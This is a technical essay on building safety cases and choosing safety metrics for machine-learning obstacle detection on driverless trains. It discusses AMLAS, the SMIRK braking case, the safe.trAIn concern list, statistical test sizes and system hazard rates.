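### The SMIRK pedestrian-braking case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) uses AMLAS to present a complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, an automatic emergency brake for a simulated car. A radar reports any object the car would hit within 4 seconds, and a neural network checks whether the camera shows a pedestrian there. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects pictures that do not resemble the training data, so that the car does not brake hard for a traffic cone.

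Borg and colleagues chose ideal conditions for SMIRK so that a complete safety case would be possible. It operates on a single-lane country road at up to 70 km/h, in clear daylight and without other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, who is always upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

The safety case still became large. AMLAS prescribes 34 items, including documents, data sets and parts of the argument. The team simulated 5,028 scenarios, which produced about 185 gigabytes of data, and formally inspected two of the main documents. Ten authors from six organisations took part in the two-year project.

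The following table gives three of the requirements with the results on the verification data:

| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses within 50 metres | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per picture within 80 metres | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five pictures with two or more misses, within 80 metres | 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

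Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, which is true of the averages in the last column. But the anomaly detector, while reducing false detections, caused 2,762 additional misses in the verification data. Of these, 2,546 were of men, and every man in that data set was a construction worker. The training data contained no construction workers, so the anomaly detector apparently rejected many of them as unfamiliar. This would be a serious fault on a railway, where track workers wear similar clothing.

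The averages also hide how SMIRK performs on partly covered pedestrians. It missed 226 of 1,031, or 22%. These pedestrians appear in only 0.5% of the pictures, so they barely affect the overall result, but SMIRK's own requirements include adequate performance in every situation within its ODD.

The third row also contains a discrepancy. The paper's list of requirements allows two or more misses in only 1% of sequences, but the test results use a limit of 3%. SMIRK's 2.3% meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. An assessor would have to find the mistake, whichever figure it is, among 34 items.

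Borg and colleagues also point out a weakness in their tests for false detections. The simulator offered few objects that could pass for a pedestrian, so they used spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. SMIRK rejected all of these shapes, but this is weak evidence that it would not brake for a dog or a bush.

### The Landscape of AI Safety Concerns

Zeller and Schnitzer object that the argument for SMIRK is huge, even though its ODD is so restricted, and that it remains unclear whether the argument is complete and detailed enough. The safe.trAIn project therefore started from AI safety concerns, the properties of machine learning that may make a system unsafe. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, describe the method in four steps:

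1. The team lists the concerns that apply to its system. If it uses no synthetic data, for example, it can leave out the concern about them.
2. It breaks each concern down into sub-goals for its own use case, until each sub-goal is narrow enough to measure or review.
3. For each sub-goal, it writes at least one verifiable requirement, which the evidence either meets or does not.
4. It assigns a metric or mitigation measure to each requirement and to a stage of the life cycle, and improves the system until it meets the requirement.

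One example from Schnitzer and colleagues is the concern "inaccurate data labels" for a network that marks which pixels of a picture belong to the track. If one annotator marked only the steel rails and another marked the whole track structure, the network would learn a mixture of the two. The researchers derive three sub-goals from this concern: a sound labelling process, evidence of how labelling errors affect the model, and an automatic search for wrong labels.

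For the first sub-goal, the annotators must follow a guideline and pass a test on it. For the second, a person reviews a fixed percentage of the labels. The team also trains the same network twice, once with accurate labels and once with deliberately inaccurate ones, and the performance of the two versions may differ by no more than a fixed amount. For the third, a program flags suspicious labels, which the team then corrects or removes.

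Some requirements can be checked without a numerical test result. For the concern "poor model design choices", Schnitzer and colleagues suggest that a certain number of independent experts should approve the reasons for the design. Their table lists each concern with its life-cycle stage, requirement and measure, so an engineer can filter it for, say, everything due during data collection.

### Fog and heavy rain on a regional line

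"Lack of robustness" means that a model performs poorly when conditions change. Schnitzer and colleagues divide it into deliberate manipulation of the images, difficult conditions that the ODD lists, and conditions nobody has thought of. They use a written argument to exclude manipulation, because the project's risk analysis rated such an attack extremely unlikely. They require a minimum score for each difficult condition but don't specify any of the values.

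This example uses invented figures for the person detector. Suppose the ODD includes heavy rain, and fog with a visibility of at least 300 metres, and the train slows to 60 km/h in either. At a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, it needs about 139 metres to stop, plus another 33 metres for a reaction time of 2 seconds. The detector therefore has to report a person by the time the train is 175 metres away. The team applies the 1% target directly to the detector, although a second, independent sensor might justify a looser limit.

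| Sub-goal | Verifiable requirement | Metric or measure | Life-cycle stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate manipulation is not a relevant risk | Experts in safety, AI and railways approve a written justification | Risk analysis | System design |
| The detector finds people in fog | No miss in 300 independent encounters at 175 metres | Share of people detected | Model verification |
| The detector finds people in heavy rain | No miss in 300 independent encounters at 175 metres | Share of people detected | Model verification |
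| No unknown condition defeats the detector | At least 99% detected in newly discovered difficult cases | Systematic search for changes to a picture that cause a miss | Model verification |

If a detector misses nobody in 300 encounters, that supports a miss rate below 1% with about 95% confidence. Suppose the detector misses nobody in 300 encounters in heavy rain and 1,400 in dry weather, but misses 9 people in 300 encounters in fog. Its miss rate over all 2,000 encounters is 0.45%, well below 1%, but its miss rate in fog is 3%, so it fails the requirement there.

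The team could record more people in fog and retrain the model. It could also have the train slow to 40 km/h in fog, which reduces the total reaction and stopping distance to about 84 metres, so the detector only needs to find people at 85 metres. Either way, the team needs new encounters for the next test.

Fog is rare on most lines, and a test team cannot schedule it. Schnitzer and colleagues expect a shortage of real data and suggest altering real images by computer, for instance by changing their brightness and contrast, but they add that the team must then justify that these images reflect reality. This justification falls under another concern on the list, "problems with synthetic data", which safe.trAIn could not show to be mitigated. If the 300 encounters in fog are artificial, the evidence for robustness depends on this unfinished justification.

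### What safe.trAIn could show for each concern

The project ran from January 2022 to March 2025, including an extension of three months. Zeller and Schnitzer report the following for its 22 concerns:

| Result | Number | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed by measurement | 7 | Discriminative data bias, inaccurate data labels, insufficient data representation, inappropriate data splitting, over- and underfitting, lack of explainability, lack of robustness |
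| Addressed by tests on the target hardware or in the field | 2 | AI-related hardware issues, operational data issues |
| Addressed by documents, reviews and established development practice | 8 | Inadequate specification of the ODD, inadequate planning of performance requirements, insufficient development documentation, inappropriate transparency to stakeholders, untrustworthy data sources, missing data understanding, poor model design choices, integration issues |
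| Not shown to be mitigated | 4 | Problems with synthetic data, unreliability in corner cases, uncertainty, data drift |
| Not relevant | 1 | Concept drift |

"Addressed" means that the project identified suitable methods and applied many of them, not that a finished detector passed. According to the project's final report by Fraunhofer IKS, the metrics had no defined thresholds, so the researchers could judge each one's contribution only qualitatively. Together with the developers of each metric, they decided whether it had already proved a sub-goal or could plausibly help prove one. The method depends on requirements that the evidence either meets or fails, and it is still undecided whether the evidence meets the numerical ones.

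Explainability scores can be hard to turn into a safety judgement. The project tested whether its obstacle detector had learned the concepts of a person and a vehicle on the rails, and found both. However, the two concepts received identical scores, which Zeller's keynote interprets as a sign that the network relied on a context they share. If that context is the track around the object, the network may be detecting obstacles correctly for a poor reason. The keynote also notes that there is no clear guidance on how to interpret such scores or where to set a threshold.

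The four unresolved concerns need different kinds of work:

- **Synthetic data:** Schnitzer and colleagues propose two tests. The model should perform about equally well on real and synthetic pictures, and its internal values should have similar distributions for both. Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that has shown this convincingly enough.
- **Corner cases:** The project lacked a method for finding them. During operation, the train would also need a reliable way to recognise scenes unlike any in the training data.
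- **Uncertainty:** A model can be uncertain because a picture is poor, because it has seen too few similar examples, or because conditions have moved outside its intended domain. Zeller and Schnitzer write that the project did not address this concern, although the keynote mentions a partial implementation in the software that combines the sensors.
- **Data drift:** The pictures in service may gradually come to differ from the training data, for example as vegetation grows or clothing changes. Methods for detecting this exist, but the project did not apply them to its train.

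Most of the measured concerns are about data and models that the developers can examine before release. The unresolved ones are mainly about situations that those data may not represent, and the annex of EN 50716 also describes this problem. A driverless train is most likely to need additional protection in these situations, so the result is not as good as 17 out of 22 sounds.

Concept drift means that the correct answer for a given picture changes. Zeller and Schnitzer exclude it because people will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. This seems reasonable, since a new kind of vehicle at a level crossing would count as data drift.

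The project intended the list of concerns to be only one part of the safety case. Zeller's keynote places it in the first of five "pillars", the development process. The others are a design with redundant sensors and algorithms, an understanding of why the system reaches its results, tests with real and simulated data, and monitoring during operation. Strength in one pillar is meant to compensate for weakness in another. For example, a lidar program without machine learning might find a type of object that was missing from the camera network's training data.

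It is still unclear how much one pillar can compensate for another, and some pillars share weaknesses. Monitoring could protect against corner cases, but it needs a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar scenes, which the project lacked. The keynote shows a monitor correctly flagging a shopping trolley and a signal box as unfamiliar. These examples show that the method can work, but they don't establish how often it would fail.

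### Completeness, effort and thresholds

AMLAS covers the whole path from the vehicle's safety requirements to the installed model, but it does not assume any particular weakness of machine learning. For example, its data stage requires the team to consider the gap between the team's recordings and the real environment, but does not specify how to test whether artificial rain is realistic. A team can fill in every part of its argument pattern and still overlook a problem that specialists know well. The Landscape of AI Safety Concerns lists such problems, which makes a team less likely to overlook them.

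Zeller and Schnitzer do not claim that their list of concerns is complete. They defend it on the grounds that it reflects the state of the art, that it is comparable to established ways of identifying hazards, and that a team should add any concern its own use case reveals. This is a fair defence, since nobody can prove that a hazard log is complete either. However, railway engineers can check a hazard log against a long history of accidents. Learned obstacle detection has hardly any operating history on railways, and its list of concerns comes mainly from research papers.

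Breaking a concern into sub-goals can also fail, because a team may meet every sub-goal without solving the original problem. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge this and note that it affects all top-down arguments. They also state that addressing the concerns does not produce an estimate of how likely the system is to cause harm. A team that uses only the landscape would therefore still have to show that the detector meets the 1% target. AMLAS builds the link to such a target into its first two stages, which is its main advantage.

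The effort the two methods require is difficult to compare because SMIRK provides a complete example of AMLAS, while Schnitzer and colleagues illustrate their method with only three concerns and one component. Those three concerns fill ten rows of the table. At the same rate, 21 relevant concerns would need about 70 rows for a single network, and an obstacle detection system contains several networks. Software can produce some of the evidence automatically each time the developers train the model, but people still have to conduct the reviews and interpret some of the measurements, such as three-dimensional charts of data quality.

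Neither method supplies thresholds. Under AMLAS, developers should in principle derive them from the vehicle's safety requirements. But Borg and colleagues took one of SMIRK's main limits, an accuracy of 93% within 80 metres, from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and then checked whether the system could meet it. Such a check can show that a threshold is achievable, but not that it is safe. A driverless train also could not simply adopt SMIRK's limit of 7% for missed pedestrians, because SMIRK assists a driver who can brake. Paterson and colleagues list how to define precise metrics for safety requirements as an open question.

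Under the landscape, a team of safety engineers, AI specialists and railway experts sets the thresholds by judgement. If the team records its reasons, an assessor can follow the judgement, but cannot check it as easily as a calculation. Fraunhofer IKS drafted a proposal for a DIN specification on choosing metrics for safety-critical AI, including how these experts should work together. The project dropped the proposal because important partners lacked the resources and other standards took priority.

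A team can combine the two methods. In safe.trAIn, the process for developing data and models was partly based on AMLAS, and the researchers assigned the concerns to the stages of that process. This combination seems the best option at present, because AMLAS connects the argument to the safety target and the list of concerns helps the team find where each stage could go wrong. It will probably take more work than either method alone.

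### Argument templates from 2026

Newer templates mostly address other kinds of AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on generative AI. Developers of generative AI discover some of its abilities only after training, often have no correct answers to test against, and may depend on a supplier who changes the model without notice. A frozen person detector avoids most of these problems because people have labelled the correct answers and the railway can control when the model changes.

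Their classification of arguments is still useful for the train. A comparative argument claims that a system is no worse than an accepted one, while a risk-based argument claims that the remaining risk is tolerable. The 1% target has appeared in both types of argument. Naming the type at the top of the safety case commits the team to providing the matching evidence.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents patterns for cars that follow instructions in ordinary language. One is for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other that it carries out safe ones. The paper applies them to SimLingo, a driving system that runs in a simulator. The patterns would become relevant to the train if, for example, a control centre could give it spoken orders. They are no reason to abandon AMLAS for ordinary obstacle detection,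 and the paper still lists AMLAS among the current methods.

*CUBICS* (2026) is more useful for obstacle detection. It introduces a framework that gives each learned component a contract for each situation. The contract states assumptions about the surroundings, such as how often different kinds of weather occur, and a probabilistic guarantee about the component's failures under those assumptions. The framework also shows where evidence is scarce. In the fog example, a simple pass mark would look the same after 30 encounters without a miss as after 300, but 30 would support only a claim that the miss rate is below about 10%, while 300 would support a claim that it is below 1%.

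These contracts fit well with micro-ODDs, and the framework is meant to use operational data. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) likewise aims to update confidence in an argument while the system is running. A team starting now therefore has good reason to write separate sub-goals for fog, heavy rain and darkness, even if its first tests cover all three together. Evidence from service can then strengthen or weaken the claim about fog without the team having to rewrite the rest of the argument.

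## Choosing and measuring safety metrics

AMLAS and the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns both leave the team to decide what to measure and what value is good enough. A measured quantity is a safety metric only if it connects to a hazard, so that the team can explain step by step how a worse value makes injury more likely. One example is the share of people whom the train has not detected by the time it must brake. Developers often report the detector's accuracy, but it is not a safety metric.

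Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. If one picture in 100,000 from the regional train shows an obstacle, a program that never reports an obstacle is 99.999% accurate. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026), a survey of 68 studies, finds that standard metrics frequently misrepresent performance on railways, where faults are rare and a missed fault is worse than a false alarm. For functions such as braking, it prioritizes recall, the share of real cases that the system detects.

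### Counting accidents

Railways have traditionally measured safety by outcomes, such as fatalities per year or per distance travelled. Hunter and colleagues note that these measures work for both old and new technology because they do not depend on the cause of an accident. Fatality figures also show which hazards cause the most deaths. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (Tagiew, 2023) cites European Union statistics for 2021, in which 64.5% of railway fatalities came from moving trains hitting people, 34.3% from accidents at level crossings, and the remaining 1.2% from collisions between trains and all other accidents. Tagiew estimates that the train hits a person on foot in roughly 70% of fatal accidents and a car in roughly 24%.

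Accident counts cannot show that a new system is safe before it runs, and they accumulate slowly once it does. Suppose trains with drivers have one fatal accident per 2 million kilometres on a line, and a driverless fleet completes its first million kilometres without one. A fleet as dangerous as the old one would have a 61% chance of doing this, and a fleet twice as dangerous would have a 37% chance. The operator would need 6 million kilometres without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that the new fleet is no worse, and the public would bear the risk in the meantime.

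Signals passed at danger (SPADs) provide evidence sooner than accidents do, since most SPADs end without one. But their past frequency mainly reflects how drivers fail, for instance by misreading a signal, and a trained model fails in other ways. A SPAD count also leaves out people on the track. The team therefore needs metrics it can measure on the detector before the train carries passengers.

In July 2025, the German standards body published DIN SPEC 91516 (DIN, 2025), which lists metrics for comparisons with human drivers. It covers the probability of failure on demand and per hour, reaction time, time to collision, distance to the obstacle and the rate of avoided accidents. Each has its difficulties. Tagiew and Balaji point out that distance is not a usable measure when an obstacle appears suddenly, that the time to arrival depends heavily on speed, and that measuring reaction time requires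 knowing when the obstacle appeared. Nobody can give that moment exactly for a person who gradually emerges from mist.

### Missed frames and missed encounters

A frame is a single picture. The miss rate per frame is the share of frames with an obstacle in which the detector fails to report it. An encounter is the whole approach to one obstacle, and the miss rate per encounter is the share of encounters in which the system has not reported the obstacle by the last moment when a report would help. Developers can calculate the miss rate per frame from any set of labelled pictures, but they need recorded sequences to calculate the miss rate per encounter, which is the rate the 1% target applies to.

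The relation between the two rates depends on how the misses are distributed. All three detectors in this invented example miss an obstacle in 10% of frames:

| Pattern of misses | Chance of missing ten given frames in a row |
|---|---|
| Each frame is independent of the others | 1 in 10 billion |
| After a miss, the next frame is also a miss 90% of the time | 1 in 26 |
| The detector misses one person in ten in every frame | 1 in 10 |

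The first detector causes no problem in this respect, but the third misses its target by a factor of ten. A real detector probably behaves more like the lower rows, because pictures taken a tenth of a second apart show the same coat in the same light. A team can check this by recording how long its detector's runs of misses last. In the shunting-yard simulations, Schäfer and Cichon found that detection became intermittent as they enlarged the cube, then failed for the largest cubes.

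The scores most used in computer vision research do not capture this. Mean average precision, which combines missed and false detections, rates single pictures. It usually relies on intersection over union, the area that the detector's box shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two cover. Tagiew criticizes both for railway use. An error of half a metre along the track hardly matters, but the same error sideways can decide whether a person appears to be in the train's path.

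### Detection range and braking distance

A detection counts fully only if the train can still stop. From 120 km/h, at a deceleration of 0.8 metres per second squared, a train needs about 694 metres:

braking distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 33.3² ÷ 1.6 ≈ 694 metres

This deceleration is more cautious than the 1 metre per second squared in the earlier examples and adds nearly 140 metres to the braking distance. A reaction time of 2 seconds adds another 67 metres, so the system has to report the obstacle at about 761 metres.

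Late detection still has some value. With the same braking, the train reaches the obstacle at the following speeds:

| Distance at which braking begins | Speed at the obstacle |
|---|---|
| 694 metres | 0 km/h |
| 600 metres | 44 km/h |
| 400 metres | 78 km/h |
| 200 metres | 101 km/h |

Tagiew therefore asks at what distance the system has detected a given percentage of obstacles, and rejects a yes-or-no miss rate. How much a late detection helps depends on the victim. A German pre-standard assumes that a car driver dies if the train hits the car at more than 40 km/h, but that a person on foot dies at any speed. The second assumption is pessimistic, since 36.5% of the 695 people killed or seriously injured by moving trains in EU accidents in 2021 survived. The horn can also help. Tagiew assumes a car driver hears it from at most 350 metres, so the required detection range can be shorter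 for the horn than for the brakes.

Drivers detect people on the track at distances far shorter than 761 metres. Tagiew and Balaji cite German field experiments in which the median detection distance by day was more than 750 metres for rectangles with 30% contrast, but only 240 metres for a person. In Russian field experiments, by day and in clear air, observers detected an adult-sized target at 323 metres on average and a child-sized one at 186 metres. Braking at 0.8 metres per second squared, a train can stop within those distances from about 82 and 62 km/h. If the team derives its range for people from driver performance, it should state that the train will often be unable to stop in time from line speed.

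### False alarms and needless braking

A false alarm is a report of an obstacle that is not there. It can trigger needless emergency braking, which can make standing passengers fall, so the metric that connects false alarms to a hazard is the number of needless emergency brakings per operating hour. Tagiew cites a limit of 10⁻⁴ per hour from the German project KOMPAS and proposes a looser limit of 10⁻² per hour for needless use of the horn. At these limits, a fleet of 50 trains that each run 4,000 hours a year would make up to 20 needless emergency stops and sound the horn needlessly up to 2,000 times a year.

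The limit of 10⁻⁴ needless brakings per hour is extremely strict for a detector. At ten pictures a second, the train processes 36,000 pictures an hour, so the limit allows one needless braking in 360 million pictures. A team can get closer to this by having the train brake only after several detections in a row, but waiting for five more pictures takes half a second, during which a train at 120 km/h covers about 17 metres. Raising the minimum score at which the train acts on a detected box also reduces false alarms, but it also delays detection.

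The same settings control both detection distance and the hourly rate of false alarms, so a developer who reports only one of these figures can make it look almost as good as they like. Tagiew plots the two against each other, and calls avoiding needless stops the primary goal and timely detection the secondary one, partly because false alarms are the harder computational problem. That ranking makes sense for development, but a safety case should set limits on both and not let a low false alarm rate make up for missed people.

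### Robustness, calibration and data coverage

Other metrics, such as robustness, support a safety claim without counting dangerous events. Robustness is the detector's ability to keep giving the right answer when the input changes slightly. It matters for safety because no picture in service will exactly match one from the test. To measure it, engineers can make 1,000 copies of a picture with small changes in brightness or noise. If the detector finds the person in the original but misses them in 30 of the copies, its local error rate is 3%.

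Calibration measures how closely the detector's confidence scores match how often it is right. Of 1,000 boxes with a score of 0.9, about 900 should contain the object. If only 700 do, the detector is overconfident, which matters when the braking software relies on the score. This kind of calibration covers only the boxes the detector draws, so a detector that draws no boxes around children can still be perfectly calibrated.

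Data coverage is the share of relevant situations for which the test data contain enough examples. To assess it, Gleirscher and colleagues calculate how many random samples it takes for every class of obstacle to appear at least once. With 20 equally common classes, the average is 72. A class that makes up only 0.1% of all obstacles needs 2,995 samples to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. By the same calculation, a team that finds only known classes in 2,995 samples can argue that unknown types are rare, but not that none exist.

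In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues doubt the value of measuring coverage inside the network, such as the share of units the tests activate. Unlike the variables of a program, individual units have no clear meaning, so such coverage may be unrelated to the property the team wants to test.

### Averages and rare cases

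Average performance can conceal situations that occur rarely but that the system consistently handles badly, which Hunter and colleagues give as a reason for developing SACRED. Suppose a detector finds 9,900 of 10,000 objects in a test, a detection rate of 99%. It finds only 40 of the 100 people lying on the track, but 9,860 of the other 9,900 objects. The next version might find only 20 of the people lying down, but 9,890 of the other objects. Its average would rise to 99.1%, and a team that looked only at the average would release it.

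The average also depends on the mix of test cases. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a program that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs correctly measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs correctly measures 86%. With the actual ratio of dogs to cats in Germany, about 3 to 4, the accuracy is 90.7%. In the railway example, if people lying down made up 5% of encounters on the line instead of 1%, the first detector's rate would fall from 99% to 96.6%.

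Wiesbrock addresses this problem by attaching probabilities to the description of the operational design domain (ODD). The team enters how often each condition occurs and how conditions depend on one another, such as temperature on the season. An algorithm then calculates how often each combination occurs, and the team draws its test cases in those proportions. Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling for automatic train operation. The method makes the average meaningful, provided the probabilities are right. However, if the true share of people lying down is 1%, a representative sample of 10,000 would still contain only 100 of them, and their poor result would go unnoticed unless somebody looked for it.

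Testing by micro-ODD solves this problem because each small part of the ODD has its own result and pass criterion. A result of 40% for people lying on the track would fail, whatever the results elsewhere. The team can still obtain a realistic average by weighting each result by how often its micro-ODD occurs. The test can then include difficult cases much more often than they occur on the line, since the weights correct for this. The safety case needs both the individual results and the weighted average, with a minimum for every micro-ODD and a limit for the average.

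### How many encounters a test needs

The fog example required 300 independent encounters without a miss, rounded up from 299, to support a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

A detector that only just meets the target will almost certainly fail this test. With a true miss rate of 0.5%, which is twice as good as required, it has a 22% chance of getting through 299 encounters without a miss. A longer test that allows some misses is fairer to the detector and equally strict about the 1%:

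| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | True miss rate at which a detector passes four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0.07% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.17% |
| 2 | 628 | 0.24% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 0.37% |

The team must choose the row before the test and cannot simply repeat a failed test until the detector passes. A detector with a true miss rate of 1% passes by luck about once in 20 attempts. If retraining leaves that rate unchanged, the detector has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. An assessor should therefore ask how many tests came before the successful one.

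As with the safety integrity levels, collecting direct evidence for an hourly rate is impractical. Demonstrating a rate of one failure per ten million hours would take about 30 million hours without a failure, or 150 years for the fleet of 50 trains. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) avoids this by using two data sets, one to set an upper limit on the probability that perception fails and the other to set an upper limit on how often obstacles occur per kilometre. A railway could collect the second kind of data with cameras on today's trains, while drivers are still in charge. If each limit holds with 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence.

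Because the encounters must be independent, the many frames recorded during one approach count only once.

Micro-ODDs multiply the number of encounters that a team needs. With 50 of them, a separate 1% claim for each takes 299 encounters without a miss per micro-ODD, or 14,950 in total. At 20 staged encounters a day, that is more than two years of testing. Even then, the team would not have 95% confidence that all 50 claims are true. If every micro-ODD had a true miss rate of 1%, the team should expect two or three to pass by luck. To have 95% confidence in all 50 claims together, the team needs 688 encounters without a miss in each micro-ODD, or 34,400 in total. The 1,728 combinations of conditions in the stop-sign example would require more than half a million encounters even at 299 each.

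Schäfer and Cichon's 56 runs were enough to find faults, and their outcome measure, a crash or a safe stop, relates directly to the hazard. But the runs were not a statistical test. Even if all had been independent and successful, they would have supported only the claim that the failure rate over the whole set was below about 5%. Simulation makes more runs practical, but the unresolved concern about synthetic data then applies. Merging micro-ODDs reduces the number of runs needed, but brings back the averages that micro-ODDs were meant to break up.

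### A reliability model for trained classifiers

Test sets contain a limited number of pictures, and a detector may fail on a slightly different one. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine local robustness with how often each kind of input occurs. They want to estimate the probability that the model misclassifies the next random input. According to Bensalem and colleagues, an error rate weighted in this way is equivalent to the probability of failure on demand. The calculation has four steps:

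1. Divide all possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct answer.
2. Estimate from recorded data how often the system will meet inputs from each cell. This distribution is the operational profile.
3. Generate random inputs within each cell and count how many the model gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its share of use, add up the products and calculate the uncertainty of the total.

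As a much simplified example, suppose 90% of the train's encounters happen by day (0.1% error rate), 9% at dusk (1%) and 1% in fog (20%). The overall error rate, weighted by how often each condition occurs, is 0.09% + 0.09% + 0.2% = 0.38%. Fog is rare but contributes more than half of this total, so better training data would help most there.

In step 3, the errors have to be deviations from the correct answer, not just changes in the answer. Dong and colleagues point out that a classifier that answers "dog" to every picture is perfectly robust but useless.

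Dong and colleagues' main worked example comes from a challenge that Siemens Mobility set. The inputs are points in a square that belong to one of two classes, which could represent red and green signals. They divided the square into 62,500 cells. The unweighted average error rate over all cells was 0.30%, which was too low because the points were concentrated near the boundary between the classes, where the model made most of its mistakes. The weighted rate was 0.49%.

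The weighted rate may also be too optimistic, since the model got 1.8% of the ordinary test points wrong. If the test points follow the operational profile, their error rate estimates the same probability directly, and the two figures should be similar. A likely cause of the gap is how the method treats cells with no recorded points. The correct answer in these cells is unknown, so the method uses the answer the model gives most often. If the model is wrong throughout such a cell, the method counts no errors. Two further data sets fit this explanation. With sparse data, the test error was 8.0% and the estimated rate was 0.83%. With dense data, the figures were 0.79% and 0.52%.

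The published confidence bound also needs checking. For the first example, Dong and colleagues report a variance of 0.000004 and an upper limit of 0.4899%, barely above the estimate. Their formula adds a multiple of the square root of the variance to the estimate, which would give a limit of about 0.88%. The published limit matches the formula only if the column labelled as variance contains standard deviations.

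Unlike a square, the space of possible pictures has too many dimensions to divide into cells. For a simulated underwater robot that recognizes six objects in a tank, each picture had 256 by 256 pixels in three colours, or 196,608 values. Dong and colleagues therefore trained a second network to compress each picture to eight values, estimated the operational profile from those, and tested a random selection of cells. In most experiments, training on deliberately altered pictures made the model more reliable. On a real ground robot that recognizes five traffic signs, however, the same kind of training cut average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81 and, according to the assessment, could reduce reliability overall.

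Dong and colleagues discuss most of their assumptions. They assume that the recorded data represent future use, although developers often collect equal amounts of training data for each class. They also assume that inputs within a cell follow a known distribution, and that the estimates for different cells are independent, which they concede is hard to justify. They expect these problems to be easier for cars, which have millions of miles of recorded driving. A railway would have to collect such data first, but recordings from trains with drivers could provide the operational profile, because it needs no labels.

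For the driverless train, the model is more useful at present for finding weak cells than for supporting a 1% claim. It covers only classification, and leaves out where the object is, how early the system detects it and whether the system tracks it. It also treats successive inputs as independent, so its result is a rate per frame.

### From missed frames to a collision

Turning a rate per frame into a hazard requires a description of what the rest of the system does with the detections. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) gives the example of an automated car approaching a stopped car. The detector's output goes to a tracker, a program that remembers objects from earlier frames, so a single missed frame is harmless. The tracker drops an object after nine consecutive misses. By a physical calculation, five more misses, for a total of 14 in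 a row, then lead to a crash.

The argument template comes from *The missing link* (2021), which separates hazardous perception errors from benign ones. It groups errors into patterns, such as all frames in which the detector misses an object within 20 metres. Salvi and colleagues also make this distinction, counting a miss as hazardous only if the object is in the region directly ahead, so they exclude a missed parked car on the other side of the road.

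Researchers tested a publicly available detector on single images of road traffic, sorted the conditions into ten groups, and excluded two in which it was unreliable. In the other eight, they estimated hazardous misses in about 23% of frames, including a margin for sampling error. They assumed a stopped car every 500 metres. A vehicle travelling at 40 km/h moves 1.1 metres per frame at ten frames a second, so it encounters a stopped car in about 0.22% of frames. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.00051 hazardous misses per frame.

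Salvi and colleagues then assume that each of these misses causes a crash. At 36,000 frames an hour, that would mean about 18 crashes an hour, which is cautious to the point of being useless as a prediction. It leaves out the tracker that they have just described. With the tracker, and with one critical run of 14 frames for each of the 80 stopped cars that the car meets in an hour, the result depends on how the misses are distributed:

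| Pattern of misses | Chance of 14 misses in a row | Crashes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Independent from frame to frame | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Either every frame or none | 23% | 18 |

The same measured miss rate could mean anything from one crash in ten million hours to one every few minutes, depending on how long each miss lasts. Individual pictures do not show this, so the team needs recorded approaches to measure how often the detector misses 14 times in a row.

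On the train, a tracker with the same rule would stop tracking a person after 0.9 seconds, during which the train travels 30 metres at 120 km/h. The critical moment comes much earlier than in the car because the train must start braking from so far away. Suppose a person becomes visible at 900 metres and the system must report them by 761 metres. That leaves 4.2 seconds, or about 41 frames. If the tracker confirms a person after five consecutive detections, the metric for this hazard is the share of approaches without five consecutive detections in those 41 frames.

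## Calculating the hazard rate of the whole detection system

Gleirscher and colleagues consider a driverless freight train that meets an obstacle once every 12 hours, with a detector that misses 4% of obstacles and a tolerable hazard rate (THR) of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The detector misses one obstacle every 300 hours, or 3.3 × 10⁻³ per hour, which is about 33,000 times the THR. They conclude from published results that neither conventional image processing nor a trained network currently misses fewer than 2% of obstacles. To meet the THR on its own, a detector could miss only one obstacle in about 830,000. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 2.5 million independent encounters without a miss.

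Engineers therefore combine several imperfect detectors and calculate how often all of them fail at once.

### Checkers, maps and second detectors

A conventional program checks the model's answer before the train acts on it. CLEARSY, a French company that develops safety-critical software, tried this for the International Union of Railways (UIC). CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* describes a model that proposes from camera images that the track is free, and a program that checks the proposal against rules about gauge, curvature and parallel rails. The safety case has to justify only the checking program. In *Artificial Intelligence and safety* (2025), CLEARSY reports success and announces a UIC recommendation based on the method.

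"The track is free" is the right answer to check because it is the dangerous one. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) mentions a different check, in which conventional software confirms the boxes that a network has drawn. This can expose false alarms, but it cannot find a person for whom the network drew no box. CLEARSY's rules may have a gap too, because they might still pass a proposal in which the network marks two unbroken parallel rails while somebody is standing between them.

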